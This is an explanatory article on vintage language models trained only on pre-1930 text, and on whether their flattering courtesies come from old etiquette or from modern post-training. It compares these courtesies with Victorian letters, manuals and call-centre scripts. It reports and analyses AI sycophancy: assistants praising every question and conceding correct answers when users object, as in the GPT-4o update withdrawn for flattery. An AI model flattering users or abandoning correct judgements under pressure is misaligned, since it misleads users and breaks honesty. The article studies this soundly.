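# Modern Assistant Politeness and Flattery in Language Models Trained on Historical Text

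## Language models trained only on old text, and how they learn to converse

A period model is a language model whose first, main training used only text written before a stated cutoff date, such as 1913 or the end of 1930. Researchers also call these vintage or historical language models. Several can hold a conversation, but only after further training, and old books contain little ready-made material for it. Politeness in their replies can therefore come from the old text or from the later training.

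A model with a 1930 cutoff, asked why the Roman republic fell, might begin by thanking the user for an excellent question. A Victorian correspondent or a commercial chatbot of the 2020s might have written something similar, and the words alone do not show which the model is imitating, since all of them were in common use in 1860. Press coverage has sometimes taken the answer for granted. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* recommended a period model called talkie to readers tired of chatbots that flatter them. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, who built talkie, are more cautious, and acknowledge in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that its later training has shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways.

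### What a base model does with a question

Each of these systems begins as a base model, which has finished its main training on raw text but has not yet been taught to converse. During this training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After billions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

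A base model only continues text. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, gave a model of Classical Chinese the opening words "The fire-wheel carriage is", using a mid-nineteenth-century name for the train. The model, whose training text was meant to stop at 1840, finished the sentence with a guess that the carriage was named for the force of fire. A base model also treats a question as text to continue. In a book from 1880, an answer may follow a question, but so may more questions in an examination paper, the next speech in a novel, or a paragraph in which the author declines to discuss the subject, and a base model can produce any of these.

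In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that period models gave correct information about historical events more often after conversational training. They asked several models whether they knew of a given event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. The base version of talkie gave the right year and some other correct detail for 2.9% of 719 events from before its cutoff, while the conversational version did so for 34.5%. Some of that gain may be new knowledge, because talkie's later training used encyclopedias and other old books. New knowledge can hardly explain the gain in TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues built themselves. One variant was trained on only 1,030 example exchanges, yet its score rose from 6.1% to 20.5% on a looser measure that required correct detail but not the year. Most of the knowledge in its answers must already have been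 in the base model.

All such later training is called post-training, and it can use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of requests and replies and learns to imitate the replies. It learns that a reply should follow a request, how long the reply should be, how to open it and how to address the other person. Someone has to supply the examples, which is awkward for a period model. In *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Willison (2026) describes how Trip Venturella did this for a small model trained on Victorian books. Venturella first tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, which held too few usable pairs, and then dialogue extracted from the books, which gave poor results. He finally had two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write the conversations. When a user asked the finished model how to behave at dinner,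 it began with "My good fellow". The phrase sounds like 1880, but it may partly come from the modern models' imitation of Victorian speech.

In preference tuning, the model writes two or more replies to the same request, without needing example replies to copy. A judge picks the better one, and training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or compares another model's replies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which talkie's builders used. It is harder to see what preference tuning will teach than what supervised fine-tuning will, because it leaves only a long series of choices to inspect instead of examples to read. If the judge even slightly favours replies that thank the user, the model will tend to thank users more often without any written rule to do so.

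### The main period models

People build period models to question a system that has no hindsight, to test whether a model can work out things it cannot have read, and to learn how much of what researchers know about language models reflects the web, on which nearly all other models were trained. Levine and colleagues stress the last motive, which bears directly on courtesy. If a model came to praise its users' questions with no modern material anywhere in its training, the habit could hardly be unique to the chatbots of the 2020s.

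| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Main training text | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens: books, newspapers, journals, patents, case law | Levine and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, nearly all from Harvard Library's books | Luo and colleagues |
| Ranke-4B | several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Daniel Göttlich and colleagues (Zurich and Cologne) |
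| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | English text from before 1900 | Michael Hla |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | London texts, 1800–1875 | Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 0.98 billion | 12,262 books in Classical Chinese | Liu |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 28,035 British Library books | Trip Venturella |

Hobbyists have built others. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff that cost him about 80 dollars. The newest model in the table is Lüshi-1840, from October 2026. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues announced a successor to talkie at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. There was no sign of it by early October.

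The models' differences in size limit what researchers can study with them. Willison found that Mr. Chatterbox had a delightful Victorian flavour but seldom gave a useful answer. In the test of historical events, it got one of 492 right, and TimeCapsuleLLM got none. Researchers can study how such a model talks, but they can hardly test whether it would abandon a correct judgement to please someone, because it makes so few correct judgements. Of the models that Luo and colleagues tested, talkie is the best suited to this.

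### A cutoff date is not a vantage point

Talkie often answers as if it were living well before 1930. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tried the model before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked 100 separate instances what year it was and got a median answer of about 1860. When asked who was president of the United States, the model might name Herbert Hoover, as a person of 1930 would. Another answer named Mr. Buchanan and expected Mr. Lincoln to succeed him, which fits only the months around the election of 1860. Breen also asked 70 instances for their age, profession and place of residence. The overwhelming majority claimed to be men, and a surprising number said they lived in London. Their professions included physician, journalist, compositor and "Gentleman".

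Nothing in an ordinary conversation with talkie specifies the date. David Duvenaud, one of its builders, said in remarks reported by Futurism that the model runs without a system prompt, the instructions that commercial chatbots receive before the user's first message. He added that such models cannot yet work out their own cutoff by introspection. The wording of a request can shift the apparent date. Breen found that a request in modern phrasing produced verse in the style of the 1920s, while one in eighteenth-century phrasing produced an older rhyme scheme.

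The median of 1860, however, may owe as much to post-training as to the older print in the corpus, and Breen's test cannot separate the two. He put his questions to the conversational version, which had learned part of its manner from printed advice such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* of 1859. He remarks that the base model knows the 1920s well and that the chat version is much closer to polite Victorian conversation.

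A model's knowledge can also thin out well before its cutoff. Liu measured how improbable the annals of each successive year were under Lüshi-1840, relative to a modern model. This relative improbability rose almost steadily from a low in the 1770s, with no jump at 1840. Liu puts the real boundary of coverage nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus stop there.

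"Period" therefore has to mean a span of decades. A polite phrase from the English models should be compared with usage from roughly 1800 to 1930, especially the middle and later nineteenth century, and a form of address that would have seemed stiff in 1930 may be normal for talkie.

### Leaked facts and leaked manner

Temporal leakage occurs when facts, words or habits from after the cutoff date enter a period model. Some of it comes through the old text itself. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book reissued in 1960 with a new preface. Wrong catalogue dates can also let later text in. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced this to a likely source, a volume of American mineral statistics that passed their filter because it was dated 1882,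 the year of the series' first volume. Talkie has also learned some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945.

Leaked facts are fairly easy to check for, because a fact has a date and an answer about it is right or wrong. Luo and colleagues asked each period model in their comparison about events from 1700 to 2025. Under the strict scoring, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, and under the looser scoring none exceeded 0.9%. The scoring requires correct detail because these models often make things up, so only an accurate account of a later event is evidence of leakage. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a ‘Vintage LLM’ Trained on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie described an England–Australia cricket match of 1882 that never took place.

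Even so, a low score does not prove that a corpus is clean. A model that recalls few events from before its cutoff will also recall few from after it, even if its training data included later text. Liu checked the cleaned Chinese corpus for signs of later text other than those the cleaning rules had used, and found at least four books apparently written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The tests on the finished model had not revealed any of this material.

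Modern manner is harder to detect because it can't be dated as easily. According to Levine and colleagues, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters came out of preference tuning "speaking in listicles", the numbered-list format of web articles. Each sentence in such a reply could be true and written in good English of 1910. A search for modern vocabulary would also miss "what an excellent question". Values pose the same difficulty. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913 and that their tests would not catch this, since detecting it would require eliciting particular replies and judging them. Judging them requires some knowledge of how a writer of 1860 or 1910 would have answered the same question from the same sort of person.

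We can infer little about a model's manners from a good result on facts, because a model that knows nothing of the twentieth century could still address its users like a chatbot of 2026. The facts that Luo and colleagues traced came from misdated volumes in the main corpus, but a model can also pick up modern manners after training on that corpus, through example replies or an AI judge.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

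Sycophancy in a language model can mean two different things. Praise sycophancy is flattering the user or the user's work more than is deserved, such as calling a clumsy sonnet worthy of Tennyson. Agreement sycophancy is abandoning or adjusting a judgement to match what the user believes or wants. For example, a model correctly names Thackeray as the author of *Vanity Fair*, then changes its answer to Dickens when the user insists.

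Praise and deference, which is giving way to another person's judgement or wishes, can occur separately. A model may call a question admirable and then tell the user flatly that he is mistaken, as many polite Victorian reviewers did. Another may offer no compliments and still change its answer whenever someone objects. Changing an answer is not always a fault, because deference may rest on rank, role, evidence or a wish to please. A model should correct itself when the user produces a better source.

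The central question is whether flattery in a period model, such as thanking the user for an excellent question, is a sign that preference tuning has also changed how the model judges its users and how readily it gives way to them. The phrase may be a formula that the model copied from its example replies, with as little bearing on its judgements as "your obedient servant" at the foot of a letter. Or it may be part of a wider change, if a judge that preferred pleasing replies rewarded compliments and concessions together.

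## The courtesies of a modern AI assistant

Commercial assistants of the 2020s share a recognisable set of courtesies, the assistant register. Anyone who wants to call a period model's compliment modern first needs a description of this register. Five moves recur in it. The wordings below are typical, though each move can take many other forms.

| Move | Typical wording | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
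| Praising the question | "Great question!" | The first words of the reply |
| Validating feelings | "That sounds really hard, and it makes sense that you feel this way." | Before any advice |
| Announcing willingness | "I'd be happy to help with that!" | Before the task itself |
| Apologising when challenged | "You're right, and I apologise for the confusion." | The first words after an objection |
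| Offering more help | "Let me know if you'd like me to change anything!" | The last line |

Anyone who asks a question admits to not knowing something. An assistant can make up for this by praising the question as a sign of intelligence, which also makes the answer sound less like a lecture. It can do so regardless of the question's quality, whether the user asks for the boiling point of water or for help with a hard problem in ethics.

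Validation often combines two statements. "That sounds really hard" acknowledges a feeling without taking sides, while "It makes sense that you feel this way" also calls the feeling reasonable. If a user is furious with her sister over something the sister may not have done, an assistant that adds the second statement has begun to take the user's side.

Saying that one is willing to help makes asking a favour less awkward. It assures the person asking that the request is no burden and presents the work as the helper's own choice. This is useful to hear from a busy colleague, but an AI assistant will usually attempt the task anyway, so the offer adds little except a friendly tone.

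An apology admits a fault and slightly lowers the speaker to restore the hearer's standing. Apologising for a real mistake is ordinary good manners, but an assistant that apologises for a correct answer concedes a point it should have defended. Of the five moves, apologising therefore turns most easily into agreement sycophancy. "I apologise for the confusion" is vaguer, since it can placate a user without saying who was confused.

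The closing offer keeps the answer from ending abruptly and leaves the user free to continue or stop. It also invites another message, which suits a company that wants people to keep using its product.

### Positive and negative politeness

Linguists often analyse such moves with the theory in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which seeks to explain why speakers of different languages build polite sentences in similar ways. Their definition of politeness covers both friendliness and formality. The theory centres on face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish for others to like and approve of who one is and what one wants. Negative face is the wish to act without interference or imposition. Criticism threatens positive face, requests threaten negative face, and most conversations contain some threat to one or the other.

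A speaker can respond to a threat in several ways. The bluntest is to go ahead regardless ("Lend me ten pounds"). Positive politeness adds signs of liking, approval or common ground ("You're always so generous, could you lend me ten pounds?"). Negative politeness reduces the imposition through hedges, formality or apology ("I'm terribly sorry to ask, but might you possibly..."). The speaker can also merely hint, or say nothing. As *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the theory, the choice depends on the power between the two people, the social distance between them and the size of the request. Brown and Levinson wrote this as a sum:

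W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D is social distance, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes by the standards of their culture. As the weight increases, speakers choose more cautious strategies, moving from bluntness to positive politeness, negative politeness, hints and finally silence. Asking an employer for a loan, for example, weighs far more than asking a brother for a pen.

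Four of the five assistant moves are positive politeness. Brown and Levinson's positive strategies include exaggerated approval, sympathy, and offers or promises, which cover the praise, the validation, the announced willingness and the closing offer. The fifth move, apology, is negative politeness. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, argues that some of the dispute over the theory comes from confusing the everyday idea of politeness with the technical one. This objection weakens the sorting of the five moves less than it weakens the formula, because the sorting needs only the distinction between showing approval and avoiding imposition.

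An assistant at the start of a conversation usually doesn't know the user's rank, age or sex, unless the product has stored earlier chats. Social distance (D) and relative power (P) are then the same for every user, and the assistant can offer them all the same courtesies. Period courtesy depended much more on who was speaking to whom. According to Brown and Levinson's reasoning, a large social distance should make a speaker more formal and cautious, but assistants give strangers the warm approval that people more often keep for friends.

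Zhao and Hawkins (2025), however, conclude in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that models rely too heavily on negative politeness, such as hedging. They gave 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation or a song, and asked what the person asked would say. Each scene gave that person's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal of being informative, kind, or both. Two language models labelled the politeness strategies in the replies, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. People and models both relied mainly on positive and negative politeness, but when the performance was good, people dropped most of the hedging and simply praised it, while the models went on hedging.

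Their result does not overturn the classification of the five moves, because the models were writing lines for a character in a scene rather than answering a question as themselves. The responses were also short, which left little room for the openings and closings where the register is most visible. The result does show that "mostly positive" describes the recurring courtesies better than it describes everything an assistant writes, since a reply that opens with "Great question!" can still hedge for the next three paragraphs.

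In the same experiment, which had models choose among eight fixed responses such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", Zhao and Hawkins tested some base models alongside their post-trained versions. The choices of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correlated with people's choices at 0.66 before post-training and 0.73 after. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.66. On this narrow test, at least, the large models had learned most of their tact from raw text. A base model trained on old books may likewise have learned plenty of tact, in whatever forms those books contain.

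### Courtesy as paid work

Airlines and call centres paid people to be warm to strangers long before AI assistants existed. Hochschild (1983), in *The Managed Heart*, studied flight attendants at Delta Airlines, where she heard a pilot tell trainees that their smile was their biggest asset and that they should really lay it on. She used the term "emotional labour" for managing one's own feelings, for a wage, to produce a particular state of mind in someone else. A flight attendant's manner is part of what the airline sells, whereas a wallpaper factory worker's feelings about wallpaper need not affect the product.

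Hochschild quotes a 1980 guide that ranked Delta first for service among fourteen airlines. Its inspectors admired the "concerned enquiry" that came with the drinks, "Anything else I can get you, madam?", which is almost the same as the assistant's closing offer. They also tested the attendants by being deliberately exacting and reported that none lost her temper. Airlines used the guide to set standards for attendants, and managers quoted it in memos that reached the attendants' trainers. The taste of a few judges thus shaped how thousands of employees spoke, much as a judge's choices shape a model in preference tuning.

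Call centres are the better comparison for the wording itself. Cameron (2000), in *Styling the worker*, gathered material on seven British centres, including training manuals and assessment forms from four. She distinguishes scripting, which fixes the operator's words, from styling, which fixes how the operator says them. Managers at a directory enquiries centre required set phrases such as "thank you" and "sorry to keep you waiting", so that customers would have the same experience on every call. They allowed 32 seconds for a standard enquiry and expected the operator to sound as if she had been waiting all day for that particular caller. A car insurer recommended that operators say "that must have been very distressing for you" to callers who had been in an accident. By the time Hultgren studied such rules in *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality* (2008), employers across the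 service economy were writing and enforcing them.

Apology, validation and eagerness to help therefore have clear models in service speech, but the precedent for praising the question is weaker. Cameron quotes no call-centre instruction to compliment callers on their questions. Her closest example is a management consultant's advice to answer an effusive customer in "a tone of emotional approval". "Great question" may come more from teachers and from speakers taking questions after a talk.

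Some operators Cameron interviewed said they in practice put the supervisor's requirements ahead of the customer's, because the supervisor's judgement had more immediate consequences for them. Preference tuning carries a similar risk, since the judge and the eventual users may want different things. Cameron knew of no evidence that customers wanted the same phrases on every call, and surveys had found that they disliked dealing with someone obviously reading from a script.

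She also argues that the prescribed style draws on speech popularly associated with women and suggests lower status. Operators of both sexes complained that the role was artificial and sometimes extremely subservient. So employers in service work asked for both friendliness and deference, but a model may have copied only the friendliness.

Scripted service speech is older than the call centre. Cameron notes that telephone companies closely regulated their operators' speech before callers could dial directly. A corpus that ends in 1930 might therefore contain a little of it, although operators' set phrases were far less likely to be printed than letters or novels.

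### How the AI assistant acquired its manner

The first developers who wanted a general assistant had almost no examples of one to give their models. Fiction had plenty of robots, but few whose job was to answer everyday questions. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described such an assistant in a prompt, a passage of text placed before the user's question. The prompt opened with a description of an AI assistant that tries to be helpful, polite, honest and emotionally aware, and that is "happy to help with almost anything", so announcing its willingness was part of the character from the beginning. Fourteen invented conversations followed. A base model continuing this text would write in the assistant's voice, and the researchers then trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always there. They summed up their aims as "helpful, honest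 and harmless".

In 2022 OpenAI published the instructions it had given to the people who compared replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company asked them to consider whether a reply was helpful, truthful and harmless. For borderline cases, its rule of thumb was to choose the reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task. A rater who followed this advice had good reason to favour replies that sounded like a good call-centre operator.

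Raters may favour a pleasant manner without being able to say why. In a study by Zhao and Hawkins, people choosing between a reply by a person and one by a model picked the model's in 66% of trials. Yet the preferred and rejected replies differed little in vocabulary and not significantly in their mix of politeness strategies. The researchers guess that some evaluators ignored the scene and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

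Developers now define the character in much more detail. Willison recounts in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”* that late in 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, including supervised fine-tuning. In January 2026 the company published the full version, more than 35,000 tokens long, which it calls a constitution.

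The web now contains a great deal of text written by AI assistants, so a new base model can learn the assistant register before any post-training. A period model with a clean corpus can learn it only in post-training.

### How common the moves are, and developers' rules against them

Good figures for how often current assistants make each of the five moves are hard to find. The closest recent figures come from Anthropic, in a passage Willison quoted in May 2026. The company ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier labeled 9% of them sycophantic overall, but 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

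The classifier behind these numbers looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under challenge, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It did not count courtesies, so a reply that began "Great question!" and then disagreed firmly might have passed. Its single score covers both praise sycophancy and agreement sycophancy, so the 25% doesn't show how many of those replies flattered the user and how many gave in. To measure the register itself, someone would have to mark each courtesy in a large sample of ordinary replies and in human replies to the same messages.

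Developers' rules give indirect evidence that these courtesies became common enough to annoy people. In its May 2025 system prompt for Claude 4, Anthropic told the model to skip flattery and never to begin by calling a question good, great, fascinating or excellent. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update made it too flattering and agreeable. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, an assistant should help users and not flatter them or agree with them all the time. Anthropic's constitution also rules out flattery.

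The rules on apology have moved in the same direction. In November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to Claude's system prompts saying that Claude does not have to apologise to users who are needlessly rude and can insist on kindness and dignity. Delta's attendants were not allowed to do either, even when inspectors deliberately provoked them.

A rule in a system prompt affects only the conversations that include the prompt. Anthropic uses these prompts in its own apps but doesn't add them when a developer calls Claude directly, for instance to use it as a judge for another model. The judge then relies on the preferences it learned in training and any instructions the developer writes.

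## Courtesy in English letters, conversation and printed advice, 1800–1930

A period model's compliment is anachronistic only if people of its period did not give such compliments, or gave them in different words and to different people. Letters, plays and trial transcripts survive in large numbers, and linguists have counted forms of courtesy in them. Etiquette books are easier to use because they state the rules outright, but they are riskier as evidence of how people behaved because they forbid things that some readers did, such as picking their noses in the street.

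The most useful manual for this comparison is *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette for Ladies and Gentlemen*, which Irwin P. Beadle & Co. published in New York in 1859 and credited to an anonymous "committee of three". Levine and colleagues used it in talkie's post-training, along with a 1900 letter-writing guide by Chambers and other reference books. The manual is therefore both evidence about the manners of 1859 and part of the material from which talkie, a period model, learned to converse.

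The committee wrote for readers who had not grown up with these rules, and gave working men their own chapter. Such advice had long been moving down the social scale. In *Andreas H. Jucker, Politeness in the history of English*, a review of Jucker's 2020 book, Włodarczyk summarises the linguist's account of how politeness became an ideology of the higher classes in the eighteenth century and a means of controlling those below them. Educational books, novels and plays then spread polite manners to the middle classes.

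### How letters began and ended

A letter's closing words showed how the writer stood towards the reader. The committee gave different closings for different readers:

| Reader | Recommended closing |
|---|---|
| A man much older than the writer | "Accept, sir, this expression of the regards of your very humble servant." |
| An equal | "Accept, sir, the assurance of my highest esteem", or a form ending in "yours, very truly" |
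| A lady | "Accept, madam, the assurance of my respect", or a form ending in "yours very sincerely" |

Very small differences in wording could matter. A young man writing to an old one had to avoid "Receive, sir, the assurance of my regard", perhaps because "receive" implies an exchange between equals, while "accept" implies that the older man is being gracious. The paper and layout also showed rank. A half-sheet was rude to anyone, and a letter to a superior needed a full-sized sheet with a blank line under the greeting. A letter to an official needed a wide margin for his notes.

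The greeting and closing of a letter showed how formal or close the relationship was. "Sir" was the most distant greeting, "Dear Sir" was a little less so, and "Dear Mr Brown" implied some acquaintance. Between men, "My dear Brown" showed friendship, although a modern reader may find the bare surname cold. Closings ranged from "I have the honour to be, Sir, your obedient servant", common in official letters, through "Yours truly" and "Yours sincerely" to "Yours affectionately" within a family.

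"Your obedient servant" was a conventional way to close a letter, not a promise of obedience. In June 1804 Aaron Burr, then vice-president of the United States, used it in a letter demanding that Alexander Hamilton explain a reported insult. Hamilton declined to give an explanation and closed his reply with the same phrase. Burr killed him in a duel that July.

Convention required some such closing, so a reader could infer little from its presence. An unexpected closing, such as a curt "Yours, &c." from an old friend, was much more informative. The literal meaning of a closing was a poor guide to what it implied. In 1922 the American etiquette writer Emily Post wrote that "Respectfully" was for tradesmen writing to customers and employees writing to employers. She said that no lady should use it, even to a queen, and that a lady writing to a queen should sign herself "your most obedient"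 instead. Although it sounds milder, "Respectfully" marked a real difference in rank that "your most obedient" did not.

Brown and Levinson would class a humble closing as negative politeness, along with hedges, but Jucker finds that category too broad for the history of English. In *Positive and negative face as descriptive categories in the history of English*, he separates deference politeness from non-imposition politeness. A writer who signs himself "your very humble servant" acknowledges the reader's standing, but the closing does nothing to reduce any demand he may have just made, however enormous.

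### Requests before "could you" was common

English speakers are more careful about imposing on others now than they once were. According to Włodarczyk's summary of Jucker's account, deference became important in the Middle Ages, the eighteenth century was a "compliment culture", and non-imposition politeness is a feature of present-day English. During the eighteenth century, compliments became more personal and less ceremonial. People increasingly used thanks more to keep relations pleasant and less to express gratitude.

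Culpeper and Demmen (2011), in *Nineteenth-century English politeness*, looked for the beginnings of non-imposition politeness in requests such as "Could you lend me your map?". Taken literally, this is only a question about whether the other person can do something, which gives them an easy way to refuse. Such requests are now the usual polite form in British English. An earlier study found none in trials and plays from 1640 to 1760, where about 73% of all requests were direct.

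Culpeper and Demmen found 104 requests using "can you" or "could you" in about 1.07 million words of nineteenth-century British letters, fiction, plays, trials and other texts, or about one per 10,000 words. The rate rose from 0.6 per 10,000 words in the first three decades of the century to 1.3 in the last three. But 61 of the 104 came from courtrooms, where a lawyer might ask "can you tell me the last occasion when you saw him?" because the witness might really not know. Culpeper and Demmen attribute that wording to practical need rather than politeness. They found only 46 examples in 5.4 million words of Dickens's novels.

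They attribute the change to people moving to places where they lived among strangers, had a less settled place in a community, and came to value privacy and independence more highly. A third of the English population lived in towns or cities in 1801 and three quarters in 1901. Samuel Smiles's *Self-Help*, published in the same year as the Dime Book, had sold a quarter of a million copies by 1904. The argument is plausible, but the counts give it only modest support, because the polite "could you" seems to have begun spreading in the nineteenth century but may have risen most after 1900.

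American evidence puts the change later still. In *The Rise (and Fall) of Non-imposition Politeness* (2020), Jucker traced "please", "could you", "can you" and "would you" through large collections of American English and found that they became prominent only in the second half of the twentieth century. According to Włodarczyk, the use of "please" with an indirect request began to rise only in the 1940s. The two studies partly measure different things, since a form can exist for a century before it becomes common, and the two countries may also have differed. Either way, "Could you please tell me more?" would be much rarer in the training data of a model trained on text from before 1931 than in that of a model trained on the web.

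People also softened requests with "pray", "if you please" and "be so good as to", though a bare instruction could be polite between people who knew each other's social position. The Dime Book is full of bare instructions, which suited a manual but would have sounded abrupt from a guest.

### Compliments and flattery

Etiquette writers distrusted flattery, particularly from people who hardly knew the person they praised. Thornwell, in *Lady's Guide to Perfect Gentility, in Manners, Dress, and Conversation*, another New York manual of 1859, warned women about men who offered flattery and "profuse attentions" after a short acquaintance. A flatterer, she wrote, could "never be otherwise than an unprofitable companion". She advised a lady to keep her composure and seem not to notice, since blushing and protesting would give the man a response. Her warning would also apply to an assistant that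 opens its first reply to a stranger with praise, although she was writing about courtship, where a woman had good reason to ask what the man wanted.

The advice in the Dime Book is less consistent. In the chapter on letters, Irwin P. Beadle & Co. urged readers never to "weary of burning incense", because every heart had an altar ready to receive it. Two sentences later, it called flattery "very unbecoming, except it is positively deserved", and said even deserved praise had to be in good taste. The chapter warned that a discerning man would see that extravagant praise had a purpose, and the flatterer would make an enemy of him. Fools would believe anything, it added, but a writer who praised them would have to despise himself. The committee borrowed openly from other books, which may explain why it recommended flattery and condemned it on the same page.

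Both passages allow some compliments, depending on when they are given and to whom. A gentleman could give his partner "a well-turned compliment" as he took her back to her seat after a dance, while host and guest were to keep their compliments at the door of a ball very brief. In old texts, "compliments" often meant only greetings, as in "the compliments of the season".

The committee's closest equivalent to "Great question!" was a rule about answering letters. If a letter contained a well-worded phrase, "ever so little", the person replying should remember it and show that he appreciated it. This is praise at the start of an exchange for something the other person has just written, so the assistant's habit has some precedent. The old rule was more demanding, though, because it called for praise only when the letter contained a good phrase, and the reply had to refer to that phrase.

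The assistant also reverses the period practice of complimenting the person asked for help. The committee told a man writing to a lady to show his opinion of her taste by asking for her advice, whereas a modern assistant that calls a question excellent compliments the person who needs help. A schoolmaster or clergyman of 1859 might well have praised a pupil's question, but he would have been speaking to someone younger or less learned. A guest who praised his host's questions in the same way might have seemed condescending.

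The committee advised a man who wanted to please a lady in conversation to turn the talk to art, books or the events of the day, make her smile, and "suffer her to be superior in any encounter of wit". Letting her win is closer to agreement sycophancy than to praise. The committee recommended it because of the listener's sex and did not suggest doing the same for men, although it told him not to humiliate a less intelligent man. So a model trained on nineteenth-century manners could have learned to give way to some people without help from a modern judge.

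### Apology, contradiction and questions

The wording of apologies has changed a good deal. Jacobsson collected 338 apologies from English dialogues written before 1800. "Pardon", as in "I beg your pardon", appeared in 156 of them, "sorry" in 42 and "I apologize" in one. In a collection of recorded modern conversation, "sorry" accounted for 84% of apologies. Jacobsson warns that the comparison is uneven because writers and printers had shaped the older dialogues, while the modern ones were real speech. The figures do not show when the wording changed between the two collections. In 1859 the Dime Book still had gentlemen saying "excuse me" and begging pardon.

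Most of the apologies that Irwin P. Beadle & Co. recommended were for getting in someone's way. A gentleman was to apologise when he stepped in front of a lady at a ball, jostled someone in the street or trod on a dress. If a lady in his company gave offence without reason, he was to ask pardon on her behalf, because defending her rudeness would make him as ill-bred as she was. None of these rules required a man to apologise for an opinion merely because someone disputed it, so they don't support an assistant's saying "I apologise for the confusion" after giving a correct answer.

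Polite people did avoid arguments, however. The committee considered it improper to press a discussion to the end once it had become unpleasant, or to express an opinion loudly in company. If guests reached an awkward subject, the host was supposed to change it skilfully. These rules let people stop defending an opinion without changing their minds, whereas an assistant that gives up a correct answer leaves the user with the wrong one.

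In a letter, courtesy could even make a disagreement more hurtful. If a correspondent used improper language, the committee advised a reply that was polite "even if it is severe", because the combination would "inflict a double wound". The writer would make his point and also show more self-control than his correspondent. Here politeness increased the threat to the recipient's face instead of reducing it.

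Questions could also give offence. The committee called indiscreet questions impertinent and thought it extremely improper to speak of private matters in society. Visitors were not supposed to ask the time during a call, presumably because it suggested that they wanted to leave. Someone who asked a stranger about his marriage or his debts could expect a cold look rather than praise for his curiosity. A user who asks an assistant about such things is usually asking about his own life, and the committee would have told him to discuss them with a sensible married friend.

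The committee complained that Americans neglected visits of condolence, and said the bereaved would be greatly relieved to feel that others cared about their welfare. It advised callers to keep their visits short and choose the kindest and most considerate words. This is clearly a precursor of the assistant's "That sounds really hard". But the caller had come in person after a death, whereas an assistant may offer the same sympathy to someone struggling with a spreadsheet. The advice also did not ask callers to tell a person that her feelings in a quarrel were justified.

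Politeness also allowed small fictions. In the etiquette of 1859, a young lady who declined to dance owed the gentleman a reason, "no matter how frivolous", and he was not to take the slightest offence if she danced with another man immediately afterwards. They could both know that she had invented the reason. Jucker uses the phrase "sincere insincerity" for the gap between polite behaviour and real feelings in present-day English, but it fits the ballroom excuse equally well. Polite insincerity alone is therefore weak evidence of modern influence.

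### Shops and business letters

The courtesy expected in trade was the period's closest equivalent to modern customer service. In its chapter on business, the committee described a model man of business who gave no curt answers, kept nobody waiting unnecessarily and was "solicitous of doing what will most please". But the chapter gave more space to honesty than to manner. The model businessman never lied, raised false expectations to secure a sale or misrepresented his goods. The committee's example was A. T. Stewart, the New York merchant, from whom a child could supposedly buy as safely as an experienced customer.

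Commercial letters had their own formulas. A firm might begin "We beg to acknowledge your esteemed favour of the 14th inst.", in which "favour" meant the customer's letter and "inst." meant the current month. It might end by "assuring you of our best attention at all times". The opening treated any letter as a kindness, and the ending promised further service before the customer had asked for it. These phrases served a similar purpose to those an assistant uses when it says it is glad to help and closes by offering more. Like assistants, clerks used their formulas with every customer, without knowing much about the person they were writing to.

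Commercial formulas such as "your esteemed favour" are good precedents for the assistant's eagerness to serve, but poor ones for its praise of users' questions. A firm used the phrase to show that it valued the customer's business, without implying that the customer had written an intelligent letter. When the assistant praises a question, it credits the user with a good mind, which a coal merchant acknowledging an order had no reason to do.

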